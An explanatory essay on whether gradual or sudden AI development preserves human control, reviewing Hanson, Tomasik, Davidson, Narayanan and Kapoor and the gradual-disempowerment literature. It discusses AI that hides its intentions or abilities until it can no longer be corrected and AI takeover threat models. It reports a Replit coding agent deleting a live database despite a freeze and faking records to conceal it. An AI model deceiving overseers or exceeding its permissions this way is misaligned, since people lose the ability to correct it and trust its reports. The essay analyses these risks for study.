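# Gradual or sudden AI development: does the path change how controllable AI is?

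## What gradual development and control mean

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence disagree about how AI will match and then exceed human abilities. Some expect many companies and laboratories to make modest improvements over a long period. Others expect an abrupt change, in which one system becomes far more capable than anything before it. Both camps use the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and they have argued about how it will unfold since at least 2008. Researchers also disagree about whether a gradual path would leave people in control of the result.

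Much practical safety work depends on the answer. If AI improves in small steps and people keep the ability to correct it, developers can release a system, see it fail in minor ways, fix it and apply the lesson to the next one. Developers need to solve the important problems in advance if there is a step nobody could practise for, or if people lose the ability to correct AI along the way.

OpenAI has moved from one of these views to the other. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to picture the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do nearly all cognitive work about as well as a human professional) as a single moment. On that view, developers can only practise for the moment by treating present systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for this reason.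 The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that developers learn to make each system safe by releasing the one before it. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly argued that releasing weaker versions first should leave fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (Barnett, 2019) considers an AI that behaves well while it is weak, because its developers could still modify it, and turns on them once they no longer can. A developer who expects a sudden leap has to make sure that no system ever hides its intentions, since the first one to do so may be beyond correction, while a developer who expects small steps can deal with such systems as they appear, with the help of nearly as capable AIs that monitor them. Barnett compares the resulting failures to a bad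 product launch, such as that of Windows Vista. The comparison seems fair only if people detect the deception while they can still shut the system down, and small steps alone do not guarantee that.

The word "continuous" is also vague. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, calls OpenAI's messaging about the pace of development confusing and asks what a continuous process is supposed to mean.

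### Three dimensions of a development path

A development path is the way AI capability arrives. People who call a path gradual may mean the size of its steps, its speed, or the number of separate suppliers and components that progress comes from. These can vary independently.

The most careful definition of step size comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and likely course of AI. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. The group expresses its size in years: how long the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* adds that one then subtracts the time that really passed:

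discontinuity in years = (gain ÷ past gain per year) − years elapsed

Suppose a technology had been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new version now reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100. Its example, a 2007 jump in computer chess, was a discontinuity of a bit over five years.

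The old trend need not be a straight line. If a score has been doubling every year and goes from 100 to 800 in three years, that is three doublings in three years, exactly on trend, and the discontinuity is zero even though the score has grown eightfold. What the measure picks up is departure from expectation. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes continuity as a measure of surprise for much the same reason. (Lumpiness is a looser, related term: the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances and not many small ones.)

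This involves a fair amount of judgement, because someone has to choose the metric and decide where the old trend began. A metric that starts from zero has no earlier trend, so AI Impacts handles such cases separately. The choice of metric is also disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and the best-known proponent of the view that takeoff will be sudden, objects that progress may look smooth on a graph that people only know how to draw afterwards, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of one of his debates.

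Small steps can follow one another quickly. Barnett's example is the generative adversarial network, a technique for generating images. In 2014 it produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the pictures were close to photorealistic. Each paper in those four years made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power, and no project leapt ahead.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, quantified the same possibility for AI as a whole. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to automate the tasks and could make the necessary adjustments within a year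 if they prioritised it.

The calculation treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" needed to train the more capable AI, a measure that combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight orders plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run. He put this at about half an order of magnitude a year with human investment alone, which gives a takeoff of eight years. Modelling investment in more detail raised the estimate to about twelve years, and letting AI take over part of the research lowered it to about five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different plausible inputs. The median was roughly three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months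 and a tenth over twelve years.

This model assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, and the three years come entirely from the steepness of the curve. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even if progress stayed continuous.

The three-year figure is useful as an illustration but is not a current forecast. It dates from 2023, the model leaves out training data as an input, and forecasters have since built newer models, such as the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The figure also covers only what AI could do, which Davidson distinguished from what AI would actually be doing in the economy. He weakly expected deployment to lag, taking perhaps ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, provided the AI did what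 people intended. Because capability and diffusion (the spread of a technology into actual use) can move at different speeds, a description of AI development as "fast" should specify which of the two is fast.

The remaining dimension is the number of sources. CeSIA distinguishes polarity, or how far power is concentrated in one system or organisation, from homogeneity, or how similar the systems are. Both matter when counting suppliers. If twenty companies sell adjusted versions of one base model, they all inherit its flaws, so a customer who leaves one company because of such a flaw will find it again at the next. But a repair that works for one company's version may well work for the rest.

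AI Impacts and Barnett disagree about whether step size and the number of sources are independent. AI Impacts thinks that a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all the others, arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere. Barnett points to the rifle, which became slightly better each decade and still gave the countries that could manufacture it a great military advantage over those that could not. The example shows that a wide gap can open without a jump. It is weaker evidence for a single winner, since several western European nations had rifles at the same time and none of them overpowered all the others.

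### Operator control and collective influence

"Control" refers to two things in this debate, and an argument that establishes only one of them can easily seem to establish both. Operator control is the ability of whoever runs an AI system to direct, correct or replace it. Collective influence is the ability of people in general to steer the economy, the state and culture.

Operator control could remain intact in every firm in a country while workers and voters lose most of their say. In such a country, a haulage company's AI plans the routes, drives the trucks and negotiates the contracts just as the board wishes, and the board could switch to a competitor's product within a week. The banks and the tax office have the same control over their systems. But the haulage company no longer employs drivers or dispatchers, so nobody there can go on strike. Most wages in the country have disappeared,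 and with them most of the income tax, so the government lives on taxes from company profits. Elections still take place, but a government that needs neither the work nor the money of its voters has less reason to do what they ask.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a drift of this kind could become permanent even while each AI system follows its own instructions. The title has become the name for the process in which people collectively lose influence as they are replaced step by step, without a coup or a jump in capability.

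Collective influence can also work when operator control fails. For example, a hospital's staff and its supplier might both be unable to stop a scheduling system from double-booking surgeons, but the health ministry could still order every hospital to drop the product.

OpenAI's safety statement includes under human control both ways for people to intervene in AI systems and deactivate them, and democratic input into the rules those systems follow. Engineers can do a lot about the ability to intervene, but whether the public keeps its influence depends much more on what happens to jobs, taxes and elections, which an AI developer does not decide.

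The number of actors also matters. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that in a gradual takeoff, people would have many opportunities to affect events, but the outcome would emerge from ordinary political and economic competition, with no one able to steer it. In a sudden takeoff, whoever had the first transformative AI would control the whole process, assuming they could direct the AI at all. That party would have a great deal of operator control and everyone else would have very little influence, so a sudden path does not simply mean less control.

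### How the debate developed

The public argument began in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on a blog with thousands of readers. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades. Yudkowsky expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik sided with a "soft" takeoff, in which many parts of society change together in response to incremental advances. He also suggested that duration might be the wrong thing to argue about, and that it mattered more whether a few developers or society at large would shape the outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to a page by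 AI Impacts, his slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, became the leading gradualist with a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff by a test that economists could in principle check. World output must double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, which doubles it in about 25 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano's slow takeoff is thus very fast by any ordinary standard, and might well count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. In a long debate with Yudkowsky in late 2021, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

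Kulveit and colleagues made gradual disempowerment a subject in its own right with their 2025 paper, but the worry is older. They trace it to Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 about a future in which evolutionary development slowly erodes humanity's core values, and to Christiano, who in 2019 thought a sudden loss of power unlikely and described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" instead. So Christiano, a prominent gradualist, never considered a gradual path safe.

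### What correction requires

The hope that people can fix AI's problems as they appear depends on a correction loop, in which people notice a failure, understand it and fix it before the next change arrives. The arguments on both sides are organised below around four conditions that such a loop needs to work, though none of the writers above sets them out in this form.

- **Warning:** early failures resemble later ones.
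- **Reversibility:** people can undo the damage.
- **Speed:** correction outpaces change.
- **Leverage:** people can still compel correction.

A school canteen can meet all four. The caterer changes the menu every term, and one term a new sauce gives several children a mild rash. The rash is a warning, because the same ingredient could cause a dangerous reaction in a more sensitive child. It clears up in a few days, and the caterer can go back to the old sauce. The kitchen traces the ingredient within a week, long before the next menu is due. If the caterer wants to ignore the problem, parents can stop paying for lunches and the school can hire another caterer.

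The loop breaks if any one of these is missing. If the sauce had caused no symptoms until a child stopped breathing, the small scale of the menu change would not have helped anyone. If the caterer had introduced a new menu every morning, the kitchen would still have been testing Monday's ingredients on Friday. And if the school had had no other caterer and the parents no other lunch to buy, everyone could have known exactly what was wrong and still been unable to get it changed.

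The dimensions of a path affect these conditions to different degrees. Small steps make warning more likely, because each system differs only a little from one that people already know. A slow pace leaves time for correction, but Davidson's three years show that small steps can still come quickly. Having many suppliers gives customers leverage over any one of them, but it helps the drivers in the haulage example much less, because every supplier sells a replacement for them. A smooth curve is little evidence of reversibility, because a society can come to depend on a system in small steps as well as in large ones.

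The main parties also disagree about which condition is likely to fail. Yudkowsky's doubts are mostly about warning, partly because an AI that expected people to switch it off would have a reason to hide its abilities. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about leverage. In their scenario, the early damage may be slow, visible and still reversible, but people may be unable to make any firm or government act on it.

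## The case that competition among many AI suppliers preserves control

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks people will keep their leverage over AI because they can switch suppliers, just as tenants have some leverage over landlords because they can move. He made this argument in a June 2022 blog post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, where he also asked worried researchers what he was missing.

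### Many suppliers and ordinary roles

Hanson assumes that AI will develop like earlier broad technologies, such as energy and transport. He expects many competing suppliers with similar prices and abilities, and he expects those abilities to rise no faster than customers can put them to use. Each system would be about as specialised as a human worker is now, which is similar to Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of task-specific services. Hanson thinks the assumption is reasonable because most past innovation came in small pieces.

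Hanson then argues that people today mostly hurt one another through roles, such as employer and employee, supplier and customer, or one army and another. If AIs take over these roles, he expects them to do most of their harm that way too, and competition already limits that kind of harm. Workers can leave a bad employer, and an army that attacks has to face other armies. AIs may be cleverer than the people they deal with, but they will have AI competitors, and people will have AI advisers. He adds that firms and governments, which he considers far more intelligent than any individual, have taken over many roles in the last few centuries without making people much worse off.

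Competition among suppliers only protects people who are free to choose among them, so the argument seems right for customers and for workers with other offers. But Hanson's list of roles also includes slave and owner, and competition among slave owners did very little for slaves, because slaves could not leave.

### From a taxi firm to an army

Hanson's example of losing control is a taxi firm that hires an AI to do its scheduling. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. All four conditions for a correction loop hold here. Stranded passengers complain at once, a missed pick-up does little lasting damage, the firm can act within days, and other suppliers want the firm's business.

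The example is easy partly because the scheduler's failure is so visible. A scheduler could also collect most passengers on time while gradually neglecting a district whose residents rarely complain, and the firm's accounts would hardly change. Hanson and a commenter who writes software argued about a similar point in the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of Hanson's later posts. Hanson said that nearly every business tracks its revenue closely and would investigate if many customers left. The commenter replied that firms often can't tell how much revenue a particular fault costs them, that switching is often expensive, and that customers rarely have more than a few comparable providers. The commenter also did not expect an AI that planned to seize power to hurt sales beforehand. Losing customers is good evidence of bad service but weak evidence about what an AI does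 out of their sight.

Hanson raises two harder cases. An AI that runs the whole taxi firm might stop answering to its investors, and an AI that runs an army might stop answering to its government. He accepts that either could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But he points out that managers and generals can already stage similar coups, and that the usual precautions mostly work. He also doesn't think one owner's loss of control threatens other people much. Where bystanders could get hurt, as with cars, planes and nuclear power plants, he wants owners to carry enough liability insurance to cover the losses.

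Hanson's argument is much stronger for a firm than for an army. A rogue taxi firm still needs banks, courts and an electricity supplier, and its passengers can switch to competitors. A country usually has only one army, so its citizens cannot switch to another, and foreign armies mostly protect their own countries. An AI in direct command of armed drones also would not need to persuade thousands of soldiers to join a coup, as a human general would.

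### Selling partial systems early

Tomasik also expects people to get plenty of practice with AI before it reaches human level. He doubts that general intelligence needs all its components in place before any of it works. A partial version would be useful, and a company that had one would sell it early to get ahead of competitors, filling the gaps with human labour and narrower software. Bostrom suggested that an AI might cross a threshold in reading ability and suddenly absorb the whole internet. Tomasik replies that an AI that reads like a ten-year-old would come after one that reads like a six-year-old, and that developers would already have given the earlier one the internet to read.

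Society would therefore go through many upheavals before human-level AI arrived, and would by then have a range of tools nearly as capable. Tomasik cites the flash crash of 2010 as a precedent. Automated trading drove prices down too fast for people to follow, and an automatic circuit breaker stopped the fall. One machine did contain another, but only because people had installed the breaker beforehand and knew what it should detect. Experience of earlier upheavals would help much less with a new kind of failure.

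The answer to Tomasik's question of who will shape the outcome affects whom to try to influence. If a few developers decide, anyone who wants a better outcome should concentrate on a core group of experts, or on the companies and armed forces that employ them. If society decides, institutions and non-technical thinkers matter too, because they influence how people deploy AI and how much research takes place. Tomasik leans towards the view that society will decide, but accepts that a government might nationalise the research and keep it secret. The current market looks like a mixture of the two. Thousands of businesses decide what to use AI agents for, but three providers supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI agents.

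Tomasik also points out that the market could weaken control. An AI with the goal of spreading could become a product that many people install, and its copies might then be able to take over infrastructure without any sudden leap in ability. He finds this more plausible than takeover by an AI that rapidly improves itself.

### Do AI systems fail independently?

Hanson claims that one owner's loss of control hardly threatens other people. That depends on failures staying separate, which they may not do with three main providers. Trout and colleagues warn that a defect in one provider's model would affect thousands of insured businesses at once.

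Businesses can each choose sensibly and still end up relying on the same model. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judges would, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

Extra suppliers may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers that language models give to multiple-choice questions. In a dataset of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random errors would have matched a third of the time, since each question had three wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the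 time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, because competition pushes every supplier towards accuracy.

They also simulated a market of twenty employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% or so (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been independent. Every employer had the same job to fill, so some of these applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any careful recruiter would have turned down, and the gap therefore overstates how much error the models share.

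A similar caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is to be expected, because every forecaster errs in the same direction when something happens that nobody could have foreseen. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes the general point that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would be both right or both wrong 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest, the figure rises to 76%, even if question difficulty is the only link between their errors.

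Difficulty alone does not explain why models choose the same wrong answer, though some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The cause makes little difference to the taxi firm or its insurer, because if every available model fails in the same hard situation, nobody can switch to one that works, and all the claims arrive at once. Whether serious losses of control would also coincide is less clear, since these experiments measured exam answers, job rankings and forecasts.

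The AI advisers that Hanson's argument relies on have a related weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

### How large a loss insurance can cover

Hanson's faith in insurance has some historical support. Companies that pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them, and Trout and colleagues point out that insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. Insurers' inspectors and engineers also helped halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after the law clarified liability and required employers to carry insurance.

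However, Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover AI disasters only up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and with some strain. For anything much larger, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, governments would have to provide most of the money. Nuclear power, one of Hanson's own examples, already works this way in the United States, where the liability cover meant to reassure a plant's neighbours is partly a public guarantee. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest.

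AI risk is also hard for insurers to price. The first two criteria for an insurable risk in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) are that losses occur by chance and that someone can assess their probability and severity. Losses caused by an AI that waited for a good moment to defy its owners would probably meet neither. Past claims are a poor guide even to ordinary faults when the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, as Trout and colleagues report. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most AI-related losses so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), but insurers are adding exclusions. Trout and colleagues themselves advise insurers to exclude risks they cannot yet cover, such as losses that begin with a failure at a model provider. Hanson's argument depends most on insurance for correlated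 losses of this kind.

Hanson has proposed a stricter regime for the worst cases in *Foom Liability* ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in one AI's abilities). For certain harms, owners would be liable whether or not they had been careless, and they would have to carry insurance. They would owe damages of

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that policymakers choose, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception and an AI that fights its owners for control. If M is $1 million and F is 2, an AI that does $9 million of damage with three of the signs present costs its owner $80 million. Hanson wants to make near misses so expensive that owners take steps which also prevent the real disasters. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has a related plan to let people sue over near-catastrophes,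 which he compares with Hanson's on AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast episode.

Even Yudkowsky said he could see Hanson's scheme helping if it applied worldwide. A response to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The upper part of that range exceeds what Trout and colleagues think private insurers can cover. The scheme also depends on near misses being discovered, so an AI that hid its attempt well enough would not trigger a lawsuit.

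### From organisations to more capable AIs

In *AI risk, again* (2023), Hanson compares AIs to large organisations, which he considers superintelligent compared with any individual. In his view, organisations are hard to control but competition keeps them tolerable, and he expects the same of AI ventures as long as each is only a small part of the world. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to this post, accepts that organisations are somewhat superintelligent, but argues that keeping a group of humans in line teaches us very little about controlling something that outthinks a hundred mathematical geniuses and runs a hundred times faster.

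Hanson objected in the comments that his critic kept referring to a single dominant AI, which could exist only after one AI had outgrown all the others. That AI's eventual intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. Hanson's answer is fair, and the critic agreed that a rapid gain in capability is a key part of the feared scenario. But many AIs could all become much more capable than people without any one dominating, and Hanson still needs a reason to think people could safely delegate to them.

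Hanson's 2019 post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* draws on economists' long study of what goes wrong between principals, who delegate work, and agents, who carry it out. Hanson says economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet the principal's losses still tend to be modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers, and doubts that the child would be better off with less capable ones.

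*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, concludes that this research provides little evidence either way. Despite consulting several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that somebody can enforce the contract. Both assumptions are doubtful for an AI far more capable than its owner. They also found some points in Hanson's favour. AIs are easy to copy, so competition among them might limit how much each can extract, and people would stop using AIs if they could not hold them to their contracts. But the example of the young monarch is reassuring partly because the child will eventually catch up with the advisers, whereas people may never catch up with AI.

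Hanson himself summarizes the research as showing that delegation gets harder when agents can easily coordinate. He thinks it implausible that rival AIs would merge into one bloc, and their different builders and owners give some reason to agree. But they would not need to merge to coordinate. The European powers competed fiercely in the nineteenth century and still agreed on how to divide most of Africa.

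### When to start work on control

Hanson also assumes that people design better controls once they can see what they need to control. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have known too little to help. He argued that resources people save now will be available later, when they know more. At the time, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

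This was sensible advice about systems that nobody had seen, but companies now sell AI agents, and these agents fail in specific ways. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that was told to freeze all changes but deleted a live database and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. By Hanson's own rule, there is now a good case for a lot of work on controlling such agents. People can still disagree about how far the results will carry over to much more capable successors.

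### What Hanson and Tomasik concede

Competition lets each customer replace its own AI, but it gives nobody a way to correct a drift that all the AIs share. Hanson accepts this, and has written that researchers trying to design AIs whose values will not drift might succeed if there were one main system. With many systems of similar ability, stopping the drift would require strong global governance, which he does not expect soon. Competition could add to the drift if firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson treats the worry about drift as a worry about change in general, like older fears about immigration or rebellious young people, and not as a reason to single out AI. He suggests that anyone who holds it should try to slow change of every kind.

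Tomasik grants that even in a soft takeoff, people will eventually be unable to keep up with the speed of AI thinking, as already happens in some automated share trading. They would then have to hand control to human minds running on faster computers, to AIs they had come to trust, or to a combination of the two. Rival AIs of similar ability might keep one another in check for a while. In the long run, though, Tomasik thinks a single power or a stable coalition is likely to prevail, because a ruler that can reprogram its subordinates to want to obey has little to fear from rebellion.

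## The case that slow adoption keeps people in charge

Hanson expects people to keep their leverage over AI because they can switch suppliers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will stay in charge mainly because they will have time. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, argues that powerful technologies take decades to change society, no matter how quickly they improve, and that people can use those decades to decide what AI may do.

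The word "normal" has misled some readers. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be transformative in the same way. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that AI's social effects will be hard to predict, as the popularity of AI companions already was. They reject the picture of AI as something like a new species that will determine its own future.

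### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use across a whole society, which often also requires changes to organisations, customs and laws.

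Suppose a laboratory trains a model that reads contracts far better than its predecessor. A software company then has to build a product around it, with access to a law firm's files and some way to check the answers. Individual lawyers have to decide to try the product. Law firms have to rethink how they train juniors and what they charge for, and insurers and courts have to settle who pays when the software misses a clause. If the model takes one year, the product three and the changes to the legal profession fifteen, a breakthrough that let the laboratory train the model in a day would bring the end result forward by only about a year.

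On this view, a sudden advance in methods therefore need not cause a sudden change in effects. The reasoning assumes that better AI does not also shorten the later stages, and that AI cannot do much harm before it has gone through them. Most of the debate since then has been about these two assumptions.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes limits on the speed of AI's development and adoption at every stage. It is least committed to the limits on invention. It says that researchers crowd around popular ideas (the field neglected neural networks for decades) and that a flood of papers can make it harder for a new idea to get noticed. But it says its argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

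Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and losing a game harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better software. This took over two decades because each round put people in danger. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for the delay. Developers have to wait for real failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects.

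Unreliable products also spread slowly. Narayanan's group at Princeton points out that an AI agent with a score of 70% might complete the same seven tasks out of ten every time, or might fail unpredictably at any of them. A company can safely give the consistent agent the tasks it always gets right but can do little with the erratic one, and both get the same score on the usual benchmarks. The group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Narayanan (2026) reports in *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a conference keynote, that accuracy rose sharply over that period while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

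Safety concerns slow adoption further. "Against Predictive Optimization" lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or prospects, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is information that comes too late for an early warning. This is a good argument for caution, but it is weaker evidence that adopters are cautious in practice, because hospitals were already using the tool when the problem came to light.

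### Electricity, office work and self-driving cars

The main historical example for this case is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electrification hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. A factory that just replaced its steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Firms could only work out how to do this by experimenting.

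AI might need less time than electricity did, because it runs on computers that firms already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. But much of electricity's delay came from reorganising work, and firms that want large gains from AI probably have to do that too.

The dangers of electricity appeared well before most of its productivity gains. Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers' response to electrical fires, dates from only twelve years after Edison's station opened. It is mildly encouraging that people responded early, but slow economic effects are not good evidence that risks will also arrive slowly.

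People also use AI for only a small part of their office work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* put the share of work hours at 5.3% in August 2026, when 40.5% of employed people used generative AI for work. If those people work average hours, they use it for about 13% of their working time, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week.

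The share has not grown steadily. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put it at 5.2% for January and February 2026, TechInformed reports. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the tracker's own figure for May as 6.3%. Some of this may be survey noise. Still, AI models improved a great deal between January and August, with no sign of a matching jump in the time people spent using them.

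The tracker gives less support to another of the authors' suggestions, that generative AI may be spreading more slowly than personal computers did. Generative AI took about a third as long as the PC to reach a similar share of workers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its adoption as "widespread but shallow". An earlier version of the paper reported that at least one worker in five used it in 80% of occupations, but Bick and colleagues also found that in most of these occupations fewer than half of workers did.

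The essay's best evidence that slow adoption leads to better control comes from four self-driving car companies. Waymo reportedly expanded cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber sold its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Tesla, which critics have accused of using its customers as test drivers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when the essay appeared. The essay argues that the link between safety and success is causal.

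Four companies is a small sample, and Waymo's early start and Google's money may also explain its success. But the account of Cruise is convincing, because a regulator took away its licence after things went wrong. A car crash is public, and people can usually tell which car was responsible. The paper accepts that social media turned out differently, partly because its harms are much harder to trace to a product. The harm from an AI that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people would probably be hard to trace too.

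### Keeping capability from becoming power

Slow adoption gives people more time, but that helps only if they can use it to stay in control. *AI as Normal Technology* describes the feared loss of control as a chain of causes: AI becomes more capable, its capability gives it power to change the world, and with enough power it escapes human control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, giving AI goals that match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can keep capable AI from gaining power.

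Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. A company that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers can let the agent read invoices and use one bank account, but keep it out of the payroll system. Security engineers call this least privilege. The company can delay each payment by a day so that staff can cancel mistakes. A circuit breaker, like the one that stopped the flash crash, can halt all payments if the daily total passes a limit, and a fail-safe can return the job to a clerk if the agent malfunctions. Monitoring software can pass unusual payments to a person, and auditors can test the agent before launch and at intervals afterwards. These measures work even if nobody knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

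A manager could also approve every payment, but the authors doubt this would work, because the manager would soon approve payments without reading them or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing how it does it. Industrial work changed in a similar way when machines took over manual labour, and many factory jobs now involve programming robots, watching production lines and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan compares this to a crane, which does the lifting while its operator decides where the beam goes. The paper expects market forces to provide most of the incentive to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using, and it calls for regulation where that incentive is too weak.

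As with Hanson's taxi firm, though, market forces mostly catch the errors that cost the user money. The oversight jobs may also exist mainly on paper. In *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Narayanan himself warns of the "moral crumple zone", an arrangement in which an employee takes the blame for an automated system without having the knowledge or authority to control it. A company with many such employees would appear to have plenty of human oversight but have very little operator control.

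### The most aggressive adopters

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals and courts, but that the most aggressive users will set the pace.

Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions having decided to adopt it. Another study found that the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. The group also mentions the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that its developer had apparently not tested properly. The company briefly took Grok offline, and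 people went back to asking it questions once it was restored.

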